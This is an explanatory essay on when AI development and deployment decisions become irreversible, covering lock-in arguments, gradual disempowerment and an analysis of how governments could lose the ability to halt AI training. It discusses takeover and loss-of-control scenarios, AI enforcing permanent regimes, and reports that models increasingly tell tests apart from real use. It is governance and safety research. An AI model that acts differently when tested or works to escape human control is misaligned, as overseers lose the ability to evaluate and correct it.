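# Estimating points of no return in AI development and deployment decisions

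## What makes an AI decision irreversible

A point of no return is the time after which a named actor can no longer undo or redirect an outcome without sacrificing more than it is willing to. In artificial intelligence, these actors are mostly companies and governments. A company decides whether to train a more capable system, sell access to it or publish it for anyone to download. A government decides whether to allow these actions, and how far its own hospitals, courts and armed forces should rely on such systems. Some of these decisions are easy to reverse and others are not, and the people making them often don't find out which until afterwards.

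Waiting for better evidence does not avoid the problem. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave the public open to serious harm. The dilemma would be mild if people could correct every mistake later.

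An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its weights are the numbers that determine which output a given input produces, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them on examples. Inference is the use of the trained model to produce outputs. Frontier models are general-purpose models that roughly match or exceed the capabilities of the best existing ones. Developers sell access to hosted models, whose weights they keep on their own servers, and publish the weights of open-weight models.

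### The date that matters

*The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that the date to plan around is the day when people working to reduce AI risk "lose the ability to significantly reduce" it. That day may come years before an AI governs anything, and years before the economic milestones that forecasters like to use. Forecasts of dangerous AI usually date a visible event instead, such as the arrival of a superhuman system. Kokotajlo made the argument as career advice, since a plan that takes fifteen years to produce results is of little use if the chance to help ends in ten.

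Kokotajlo gave three sketches of how that could happen. In one, a developer has a superhuman system that is still confined, nobody knows how to make it do what its makers intend, and rivals are about to build their own. In another, many weaker systems have spread through the economy, and so much money depends on them that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In the last, persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that no one can get a government to take the danger seriously. No AI has seized power in any of these sketches, which shows that the loss of influence and the takeover are separate events. The sketches are only illustrations and give no evidence of how likely such a situation is.

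One reader of the post objected that a point of no return is not a fact about the world until somebody specifies the means of intervening, and gave the example of a falling ball. A 1 kg ball dropped from rest gains 9.8 kg·m/s of momentum each second. If the only way to stop it is a net that holds up to X kg·m/s, the last chance to stop it comes X/9.8 seconds after the drop, which is about two seconds for a net rated at 20 and about four for one rated at 40. Kokotajlo accepted the objection and replied that his definition had always referred to a "we", meaning some group with some present amount of influence. He had also allowed that this influence might decline over years, in which case a single date is only a convenient approximation.

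The essayist Gabriel Alfour, in *AI Timelines and Points of no return*, distinguishes a "hard" point of no return, when AI systems can prevent people from turning them off, from a "soft" one, when people could still turn them off in principle but too little geopolitical will remains to do it. A commenter objected that political will may be absent now, emerge in a few years and vanish again, so its absence today cannot mark a point of no return.

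A lack of political will to regulate AI seems reversible, since a parliament that declines to regulate it this year can do so next year, though perhaps with more difficulty. Alfour replied that he had expressed himself badly and meant a later state in which everything is "so captive" that no independent will to govern is left. Losing that will permanently would be a point of no return. But this is a much stronger claim than that governments are currently unwilling, and it needs a reason why the will could not return, which a series of failed bills does not provide.

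Scott Alexander uses the same phrase for a different moment. In *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he defines the point of no return as when humans would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them, either because it could do so at once or because AI controlled so much of government and the economy that humans could no longer coordinate a change of course. He gives a 50% chance that this happens within ten years of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, including a 25% chance that it takes less than three years, and a 25% chance that it takes more than fifty. He calls the estimate "hand-wavey". Kokotajlo's point of no return could come well before Alexander's, since a small group of worried people might lose all its influence while humanity as a whole could still act. Two forecasters who agree on every fact may therefore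 give dates years apart because they define the term differently.

### Irreversible for whom, at what cost, for how long

Environmental scientists faced this ambiguity earlier. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, a systematic review, found that researchers use "irreversible" either categorically, for a final end, or relatively, for a change that lasts beyond some scale of time or space of interest. The extinction of a species is categorically irreversible. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses the relative sense in its *Annex I Glossary*, which defines a disturbed state as irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than that. Under this definition, the loss of a glacier that needs 500 years to regrow is irreversible on the time scale of town planning but not on a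 geological one.

Most decisions about AI are irreversible only in this relative sense, but people have to restore the earlier state, rather than natural processes. A decision's reversal cost is the money, time and loss of function needed to undo it and its effects. This cost depends on who is trying to undo the decision. The IPCC similarly treats the feasibility of climate measures as changing over time and differing between groups.

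Suppose a company offers a model both on its own servers and as a download, then discovers that the model gives dangerous help to criminals. The company can switch off the hosted version within an hour. Customers will complain, and some will have built products on it, but nobody outside the company can keep using it. The company can also delete the download from its website, but this does not affect the copies already on other people's machines. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, says that these models "cannot be recalled" once released. Users can also get around the built-in safeguards by training the model further.

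Even for released model weights, reversibility depends on who is acting and over what period. Any user can delete their own copy in seconds. A government could forbid large hosting firms to serve the model, which would put it out of reach of most people, though copies would still exist. In a few years, better models may have made the old one uninteresting. But the company that released the weights cannot get every copy back this week, however much it spends.

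In symbols, let C(t) be the reversal cost that a particular actor would face at time t, and W(t) the highest reversal cost that actor would accept. The point of no return is the earliest time after which C(t) stays above W(t) for as long as the actor's planning extends. A society can pass it because C rises or because W falls. This definition addresses the objection about political will, since a society has not passed the point of no return if W dips below C for one parliamentary term and then recovers. Both quantities are hard to estimate. A company may have no good idea of C until it tries to withdraw a system, and a government's W can jump after a disaster.

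### The act, its effects and the freedom to choose again

People who call an AI decision irreversible may mean that the act itself cannot be undone, that its effects cannot be reversed, or that it will not be possible to choose differently later. In practice, a decision can be irreversible in one of these senses but not in another.

Publishing a model's weights is an irreversible act, but it may have no lasting effects if the model is weak and nobody uses it. Conversely, a company can reverse the deployment of a hosted model by turning it off, but the effects may remain. A shutdown does not recover stolen data or restore a skill that workers lost when they stopped practising it.

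OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies a test based on effects to AI abilities that could cause "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks an ability most closely if the risk meets five criteria. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it immediately or that no feasible remedy exists. The test suits a cyberattack or an engineered disease but fits gradual harms poorly. The slow loss of a professional skill, for example, might well be irremediable, but it would probably fail other criteria because it doesn't kill thousands of identifiable people and is hard to measure in advance.

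The ability to choose again is the least tangible of these and the broadest. Governments exercise it mainly through restraint, by limiting the training or use of advanced AI, up to a halt. If restraint stops being feasible, every later decision about AI must be made without that option, including decisions nobody has thought of yet. Economists would call this a loss of option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open while learning more.

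Writers on AI safety usually discuss irreversibility under the name "loss of control", but they don't agree on what that term means. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) surveyed definitions in law and research and concluded that they were too diverse to yield a clear common one. Some definitions require an AI that surpasses human intelligence, while others require only a sufficiently capable machine. Bengio and colleagues include irreversibility in their definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

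*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) starts with whether the person or institution that is supposed to be in control can still set goals. They may have lost that ability completely, lost part of it, or be stuck with the goals they have. The paper's examples of complete loss include a truck driver who dies in a crash and a patient in a coma. Neither can set any goal, but the patient may wake up. How much control is lost is therefore a separate question from whether it can be regained, though arguments about AI tend to confuse the two. A government might lose nearly all its control over AI for a year and then regain it, or it might permanently lose a small part, such as the power to inspect one kind of system.

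### By act, by accumulation, by discovery

Publishing a model's weights is a clear example of crossing a point of no return through a single deliberate decision. Because someone makes that decision at a specific time, people at least have a chance to stop and argue about it first, whether or not they use it.

AI adoption can also pass a point of no return gradually, with no single decision that marks the crossing. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) gives a theoretical account of how this happens. When AI reduces the effort of making decisions and keeps improving, institutions have strong incentives to use it for more tasks and judgments. As they do, responsibility spreads out until it is hard to locate, and human oversight becomes a formality. Each step can be sensible and, taken alone, reversible. Bengio and colleagues use the term "passive loss of control" for the end of such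 a process, in which broad adoption and over-reliance undermine human control although no system has rebelled.

Gradual accumulation can make a decision irreversible with or without a tipping point. Some systems have a tipping point, a level at which their own feedback carries them to a different stable state. A profession might have one, if too few people remain who can teach the next generation. In other cases there is no such feedback, and the money and effort needed for reversal rise steadily until they exceed what anyone would commit. Someone watching for a sudden change would then see nothing unusual on the day that limit was crossed.

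Crossing by discovery happens when a capability appears that nobody had measured. Bengio and colleagues define emergent capabilities as ones that arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full information about the training setup. They also report that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use. A model can also become more capable after training ends. More computing power at inference can improve its answers, and Alfour argues that evaluators consistently underestimate what better prompts and supporting software can get out of existing models. If so, a developer might publish the weights of a model that passed every test, which is irreversible, and users might find the dangerous ability a year later.

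Developers try to guard against this by setting capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have said they will act. They estimate how near a model is to a threshold using indicators they can measure now. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI promises to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

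In July 2026, two critics argued that an OpenAI model had already reached the highest capability level in the company's framework. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI noted that OpenAI was already using the model internally and asked whether the company disputed the designation. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought "a plain reading" of the framework put the model at that level. These are outsiders' interpretations of OpenAI's rules, and passing a capability threshold is not yet a point of no return, since a developer can still isolate or delete a model that it alone holds. But the dispute exposes a weakness in promising to stop at a threshold, which works only if the developer knows when a model has reached it.

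### Lock-in and its neighbours

People use several terms for being stuck with a decision interchangeably, though they mean different things. A hospital might buy an AI system to read its scans, choosing the vendor because another department already has a contract there. Every later purchase then has to fit the first. This is path dependence, in which early and sometimes accidental choices influence which options remain easy to take. Entrenchment is the process by which leaving becomes harder as the hospital invests more and its staff form habits around the system.

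Now suppose the hospital lets most of its radiologists go. It has become dependent on the system, because removing it would cause serious loss before a substitute was ready. If the hospital could hire and train replacements within two years, at a price its board would pay, the decision is costly but still reversible. A hospital that could not survive those two years would have passed the point of no return, even with the same technology and contract.

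Lock-in is a much stronger condition, in which some feature of the world is very likely to persist for a very long time, whatever people later want. One hospital's trouble with a vendor falls far short of this, and the claim that advanced AI could lock in whole societies' values and institutions needs its own argument. Usage also varies. The IPCC applies "lock-in" to any situation in which past developments determine or merely constrain a system's future, which makes it close to path dependence. That definition covers a power station with thirty years of working life left, but the stronger one does not, because the station could still be closed, although closing it would be expensive.

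## The argument that advanced AI could make values and institutions permanent

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make this argument in the most detail in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by the research group Forethought. They claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and they don't assume anything more intelligent. Riedel had reviewed the case for and against in his *Value lock-in notes* (2021), and parts of *AGI and Lock-in* began as an unfinished report of his.

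The argument has three premises: people could store detailed values without losing information, AI systems could faithfully carry out those values, and a sufficiently powerful institution could stop anyone from disrupting it.

They define a feature of the world as becoming locked in at a given time if its long-run fate was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. They avoid the more obvious definition, that a feature is locked in once it is almost impossible to change, because that depends on who has the ability to change what. A ruler might be able to amend a constitution but certain never to want to. The point of no return would then have passed, even though the ruler could easily reverse course.

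### Storing values

Writing preserves more than memory does, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would think of a dilemma created by a new technology. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing a whole mind instead, such as an emulation of a human brain or an AI that had spent a long time learning what an institution's founders meant. The institution would run this mind whenever it needed a ruling.

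Digital files can last because computers can compare copies and correct errors. In the forum discussion of *AGI and Lock-In*, a reader named Trammell asked how much extra storage would keep a petabyte of data intact for a billion years. Finnveden assumed that each bit in ordinary computer memory has a chance of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of flipping each day, which gives a single bit only a 0.4% chance of surviving that long unchanged. If the computer keeps five copies of each bit and resets them once a day to the majority value, an error lasts only if three of the five flip on the same day, which has a probability of about 10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³, or 3 × 10⁻³². The whole petabyte then has a 99.99% chance of surviving. Keeping such a machine at each of five sites, for a total of 25 copies, guards against earthquakes and accidents.

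The calculation assumes that small errors are independent and that someone keeps supplying electricity and replacing worn-out hardware. Trammell also asked whether a society that spent 96% of its storage on spare copies would lose out to less careful rivals. Finnveden replied that copying every bit would be a serious handicap, but that protecting only a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, would take few resources.

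Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, accepts the storage premise. It contrasts digital rulers with North Korea's leaders, who have differed in personality, health and competence despite the regime's efforts to stay the same. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that values are too complex, and too much of them is implicit, for anyone to write them down as a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes. This would rule out storing values as a formula but not storing a mind, and the same paper holds that language models have already learned people's implicit values. The storage premise therefore looks sound, but even a perfect copy of someone's values has no effect until something acts on it.

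### Keeping AI systems loyal

Acting on stored values requires alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Nobody knows how to do this reliably for advanced systems. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in needs only an easier version, because aligning human-level systems would be enough and their values would only have to be close to the founders'. The methods could also be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban faster rivals. If people never solve alignment but keep building more capable systems, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, which might be just as permanent.

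A system that starts out loyal may not remain so. Error correction protects stored data from damage, but it does not stop an AI from changing as it learns. An AI that helps run a country has to learn about new situations, and if its values are spread throughout its thinking, as human values seem to be, learning may shift them. The authors suggest frequently resetting systems to a state the institution has already tested. For a difficult decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original system, brief each one differently and compare their conclusions. If a question kept producing disagreement, the institution could forbid its systems to think about it. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy or technological progress altogether.

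Wei Dai, another participant in the forum discussion, described how this could fail. In the example, an AI in a civilisation devoted to maximising pleasure finds a convincing argument for a new way to produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but it exploits a flaw in reasoning that all the civilisation's AIs share, so they abandon the original aim while believing they are serving it. Majority voting would not help, because it corrects only errors that differ between copies. Finnveden broadly agreed that this was an open problem for any civilisation that keeps thinking about its values. He said a civilisation could avoid it by being "unreasonably conservative" and giving no AI any work that resembled philosophy, but he thought this a bad idea. Wei Dai doubted that technology could advance under such a ban, because using a new technology safely often raises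 philosophical questions.

The loyalty premise is therefore most convincing for an institution that is willing to stagnate. Lock-in would be easier for a regime that considers its doctrine complete than for a society that wants to keep examining its values.

Formation Research suggests building regular restarts into powerful AI systems to make lock-in less stable, since restarts would give others a chance to intervene. But Finnveden and his co-authors describe restarting from a saved copy as a way to keep a system loyal. A restart could therefore weaken a regime or preserve it, depending on who controls the saved copy and what they can do while the system is down.

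### Why earlier regimes fell

No government has come close to being permanent, which seems to be evidence against future permanence. Finnveden and colleagues respond by examining why past governments fell and whether the same causes would operate after AGI.

Foreign powers ended many past regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, and the Aztec Empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their native allies conquered it. Outsiders can also destabilise a state by example. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in other countries were visibly richer and happier.

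Ageing and death force every regime to find new leaders, who may have different views. Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. The size of this effect is uncertain, however, because an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing. AI systems would not age, and medicine might stop human ageing too.

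New technology and social change have also favoured new values. Farming brought larger groups of people together and rewarded hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Proponents of the argument expect this source of change to end once there are no major technologies left to invent. It could end sooner if one coalition is so far ahead that no invention would let a weaker group overtake it.

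Revolts usually succeed because soldiers or officials join them or stand aside. A regime whose army, police and administration consisted of loyal AI systems would not depend on such people.

AI would thus directly remove two of these causes, mortality and the need for human supporters, but it would not by itself remove foreign rivals. To rule out rivals, the authors assume a "dominant institution", such as a world government, that already has uncontested military and economic power. They claim only that such an institution would be feasible if a large enough part of the world wanted it.

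Given that assumption, they argue that such an institution could afford a loyal AI to watch each person. They estimate that it cost about $10 an hour in 2022 to rent computing power comparable to a human brain's. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year, and watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion, roughly seven times the world's annual output. The claim therefore depends on much cheaper computing and a much larger economy, both of which they expect AGI to bring. They also think that far less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it prevented rivals from building weapons of mass destruction or escaping into space.

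### What the authors do not claim

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that lock-in is feasible but make few claims about how likely it is. Almost nobody might choose to create an institution they could not later change. Most people might also arrive at similar values after thinking for long enough, in which case early choices would matter less. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not claim that lock-in would become possible as soon as AGI exists, since systems with the right stabilising features might take longer to develop, or that it would need much deliberate effort. Values might stop changing by default in a world without new technologies or ageing, if it were easy to align AI with any goal.

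They regard the premises about storage and disruption as solid and the one about loyalty as less certain. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a completely stagnant civilisation could achieve it. Lasting for billions of years would require leaving the planet before the Sun makes it uninhabitable, and perhaps surviving contact with aliens. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and they consider the case robust enough to justify at least a 20% probability that this is feasible. The difference between a million years and a trillion hardly matters to governments, which plan over decades.

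### Competition as the remaining source of change

The writer Holden Karnofsky relied on lock-in to argue, in a series of essays, that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he later called it one of the two weakest parts of the series and described his own treatment as "pretty hand-wavy". He thought technology could remove many sources of change, including death, generational turnover and natural disasters. Military competition between societies seemed much harder to remove, because governments with advanced technology could still attack one another.

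Karnofsky gave several reasons why even competition might end. The first developer of advanced AI might gain a lead equivalent to several centuries. The major powers might divide up the galaxy by treaty, or settlements in space might prove much easier to defend than to attack. If competition continued, the future could still be predictable in an important way, because the most productive and aggressive beings would take over regardless of what anyone had chosen. Karnofsky was "far from confident" in this reasoning, but he thought most of his series did not depend on it, since a century in which humans hand the world over to something very different would still be their last chance to shape that transition.

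The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. His *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) reviews *What We Owe the Future*, in which the philosopher William MacAskill argues that AI could make humanity's values permanent. Hanson objects that immortality does not make values stable. Firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. Software can be copied indefinitely, yet it "consistently rots". He adds that immortality does not bring domination either, since a world of competing immortals is easy to imagine. Hanson concludes that MacAskill's argument depends on one AI project suddenly leaping ahead of everyone else, which he considers unlikely.

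Resets and spare copies keep code intact, but old software often fails because the machines and programs around it have changed. An institution could prevent this by controlling its surroundings or halting change, but only if it were already dominant. The main disagreement is therefore over whether any actor could get that far ahead. MacAskill expects an AI-driven burst of progress to turn even a small lead into a decisive one. If Hanson is right that progress will be more gradual and widely shared, no actor will become dominant, and the rest of the argument is much weaker.

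Hanson also warns that measures against lock-in could cause it. MacAskill's book proposes central powers that would limit competition between nations and give humanity time to reflect on its values. A body strong enough to do that might itself become the dominant institution. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse acknowledge in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the constitution of a global government could survive for an extremely long time with no competing states and with AI to help enforce it.

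### Lock-in by stages

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that events this century could permanently influence the future even if no regime is perfectly stable at the start. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always comes to rest. The comparison shows that past change is compatible with later stability, but not that history will settle. MacAskill had earlier claimed that societies start out malleable and later become rigid, a claim that *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, called contentious.

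Some of MacAskill's mechanisms could work without a single dominant institution. If territory becomes far easier to defend than to conquer, the first division of it might last indefinitely. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty by building it into their military and police AI, provided each could verify what the other's systems would do. Rulers who can design the preferences of new AI citizens would not need to watch them, because none would want to rebel.

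MacAskill calls a process in which short-term power becomes permanent "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for ten years uses that time to secure another twenty, then uses the twenty to secure forty, and so on. Seventeen such periods add up to more than a million years. If each step had a 90% chance of success, the government would have about a 17% chance of completing all seventeen. At 99% per step, the chance would be 84%. MacAskill doesn't estimate how reliable each step would be. His historical examples, such as the crusade that wiped out the Cathars and Stalin's purges, show that rulers often try to entrench themselves, but they are weaker evidence that rulers could keep succeeding over longer and longer periods.

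If MacAskill is right, the point of no return might come before the technology for permanent control exists. He thinks it is probably already possible to start the process leading to such control. He suggests that the founders of the United States may turn out to have started it, if the country builds superintelligence first and AI then enforces its liberal values around the world. The first step might look like an ordinary government securing another ten years in power. People could only tell in hindsight that it differed from the many such attempts that eventually failed.

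### Permanence that nobody intends

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could permanently lose influence without anyone intending it. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. Labour receives about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. A state that relies on taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content. If AI does most of the work, that pressure weakens, even when every AI system does what its owner asks. The paper compares this to states that live off oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens.

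Attempts to fix one system make reversal harder by putting more strain on another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. Citizens then depend for their income on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If they later want to change course, they can't threaten to strike, and an AI-run security force could make revolt hopeless.

Gradual disempowerment does not require anyone's values to be stored or one institution to dominate the rest. Culture might even change faster than before while people remained without influence over it. Competition drives this process, because firms and states that keep humans in charge lose to those that don't. Competition also hinders deliberate lock-in, so evidence that rivalry will continue makes a permanent regime less likely but gradual disempowerment more likely.

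Critics doubt that people would put up with this for so long. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that such scenarios treat technology as the driving force and leave out organised resistance. He says they include feedback that makes matters worse but not feedback that could slow or reverse the trend. People also react to what they expect, so fear of AI could cause serious conflict long before AI has displaced most workers. Jedlička's criticism is a little unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues discuss how states, markets and cultures might restrain one another and how this could backfire. But they show only that such restraints could fail. Jedlička establishes that resistance is likely, but not that it would succeed. A conflict over AI might even leave one side with the uncontested power that deliberate lock-in requires.

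There is some evidence that social arrangements can persist without anyone enforcing them. *Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI should have, cites historical research in which differences in values outlasted the institutions that caused them. These differences lasted a long time, though not forever, and AI could strengthen this kind of persistence. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) modelled how norms change in a population that uses AI frequently, and found that the risk of lock-in was prominent when the AI's values did not adapt as the population's did. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) similarly claims that governments might build today's moral views into systems that outlast them. But developers can retrain or replace their systems, so lock-in would be permanent only if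 they stopped doing so for some reason.

### What could be observed

None of these arguments includes a date for lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues accept that an institution could become more stable gradually, with no sharp point at which lock-in happens. A government that wants a warning therefore has to monitor the preconditions for lock-in.

Uncontested power is the most obvious of these, and outsiders could estimate it from a state's or company's share of the world's military strength, computing power and economic output. But it would probably be a late sign, because once one actor clearly has such power, the others may no longer be able to do anything about it. Progress in checking an AI system's goals would be another precondition, but it would be ambiguous because the same methods would help people detect dangerous systems.

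It is more useful to watch whether AI is replacing the soldiers, police and officials whose refusal could stop a government. This replacement matters to both deliberate lock-in and gradual disempowerment, and it could begin well before anyone has uncontested power. Much of it would happen through decisions that leave records, such as budgets, contracts and laws on who may authorise force. Secret programmes would be harder to detect, and nobody knows how much automation would be too much. Even without knowing that limit, a legislature could require human consent for certain uses of force. It could also make any rule enforced by AI expire unless voters or their representatives renew it.

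## How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Expiry dates and rules on human consent help only if a government can still enforce them on whoever is building AI. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, June 2026) examines how governments could lose that ability. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that believes that building superhuman AI with present methods would probably lead to catastrophe. His paper concerns whether governments could still halt AI development if they later decided it was too dangerous to continue. It does not depend on their wanting a halt now.

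### The regime at stake

Barnett assumes the regime proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which he helped to write. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computing anyone may use to train a model. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a chip performs. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is low, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much.

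Governments would enforce the limits by gathering AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor. Outside these centres, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would also track new chips from the factory, restrict research that undermines the limits, and let one another check compliance.

People could keep using existing models, because Barnett assumes that none of them is "catastrophically dangerous". He uses that term for any model that could cause catastrophic harm directly, substantially help to develop a model that could, or be modified to do either. Officials might well disagree about which models qualify.

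### Why training is easier to restrain than use

A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Inspectors looking for an illegal training run can therefore concentrate on large data centres. But someone could run a finished model on a cluster small enough to be exempt from monitoring. If a dangerous model existed, governments would have to extend their inspections to small clusters and also check what people were running on the large ones.

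Deleting the model would not restore the earlier situation, because other governments could not safely assume that it was gone. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training also spreads copies across many chips and saves intermediate versions. A developer that deleted every copy might still be unable to prove it to a rival government, which would have to allow for a copy made before the inspectors arrived. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

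### Fifteen pathways

Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult to reverse and four as reversible.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Subversion of chip monitoring |
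| Training limits | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and longer inference | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | |
| Dangerous models | Development; release of weights; release of autonomous models | | |
| Politics | | Public dependence and support; geopolitical change | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

The regime is possible because most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres and a small number of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips. New chips are easier to track than those already sold, because few suppliers can make the necessary equipment and new manufacturing processes usually take decades to mature. Finding most of the existing chips might not be enough if the missing ones could still support a large training run. Chips spread both illegally and legally. Barnett cites US charges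 in March 2026 over the diversion of $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, and a US decision in May to let ten Chinese firms buy Nvidia's H200.

A second group of developments would weaken the limits on training. In distributed training, developers split one run among many smaller clusters. Algorithmic progress reduces the computing power needed to reach a given ability, and a new paradigm might reduce it suddenly. Models may also become dangerous through longer inference, which a limit on training does not cover. Governments could restrict the relevant research, and Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it. But interviews and whistleblower schemes for human researchers would help little once AI could do the research.

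The political pathways include growing public dependence on AI, lobbying by AI companies and major powers refusing to admit inspectors. Leaders might also be unwilling to punish violations. A US–Chinese agreement could bring in most other countries today, but this would be harder if AI development spread or fewer states aligned with either power.

A reversible pathway can still lead to an irreversible outcome. According to Barnett, eight of the other fourteen pathways can lead directly to the development of a catastrophically dangerous model. He calls two of those eight, subversion of monitoring and refusal of inspections, reversible. A government that turned inspectors away in 2027 could admit them in 2029, but a model trained in the meantime would still exist.

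### How long a training limit would last

Suppose scientists knew how much computing it takes to train a dangerous model, and governments limited training to one-hundredth of that amount. If algorithmic progress divides the amount needed by r each year, it falls to the limit after t = ln 100 / ln r years. Barnett cites estimates of r from 3 to 60. Developers could therefore train a dangerous model within the limit after about 4.2 years if r is 3, or about 13 months if r is 60.

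In reality the margin is uncertain too, because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model needs. The same formula gives these times for other margins:

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Limit 10 times below danger | 100 times below | 1,000 times below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months | 20 months |

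Every entry assumes a perfectly steady trend. Two officials could agree that the computing needed is falling exponentially and still disagree by more than five years about when the limit will fail.

More research has not narrowed the range much. The 3-fold estimate comes from models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers only pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 and included later stages. For each level of ability, it fitted a line through the models that set successive records for reaching that level with the least computing. The computing needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold on a weighted average. The author forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

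Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Developers often don't publish how much computing they used, and few benchmarks stay useful long enough to show a trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports direct estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold and describes the method as "quite unreliable".

The trend might also change once governments limited the size of training runs, because it was measured while runs were growing rapidly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts that growth at about 5-fold a year for the largest models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that save more computing in larger runs. One was the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which in the paper's experiments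 was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A limit on training runs might therefore slow the progress that would make the limit less effective. But the paper extrapolates from runs of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to ones 100,000 times larger, and Epoch AI thinks better training data also explains much of the progress. Developers could keep improving their data under a limit.

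Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to almost two years of progress at the 3-fold rate. Officials would have plenty of warning that the limit was becoming unsafe if progress were steady, but might have very little if a comparable jump came during a halt.

Governments could respond by lowering the limit, so its failure would not in itself be a point of no return. But they would have to inspect smaller and smaller clusters. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10,000 H100s to train. If the number needed falls 3-fold each year, then after about 5.9 years, 16 H100s could train an equivalent model in the same time. If it falls 60-fold each year, 16 would be enough after about 19 months. Hardware also gets cheaper, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*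 (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. Even at the 3-fold rate, the cost of training a model of a given ability would therefore fall almost 4-fold a year.

Eventually a single consumer graphics card might be enough, and governments would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and consider it morally undesirable. By then, most governments would have passed the point of no return.

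### Can anyone date the crossing?

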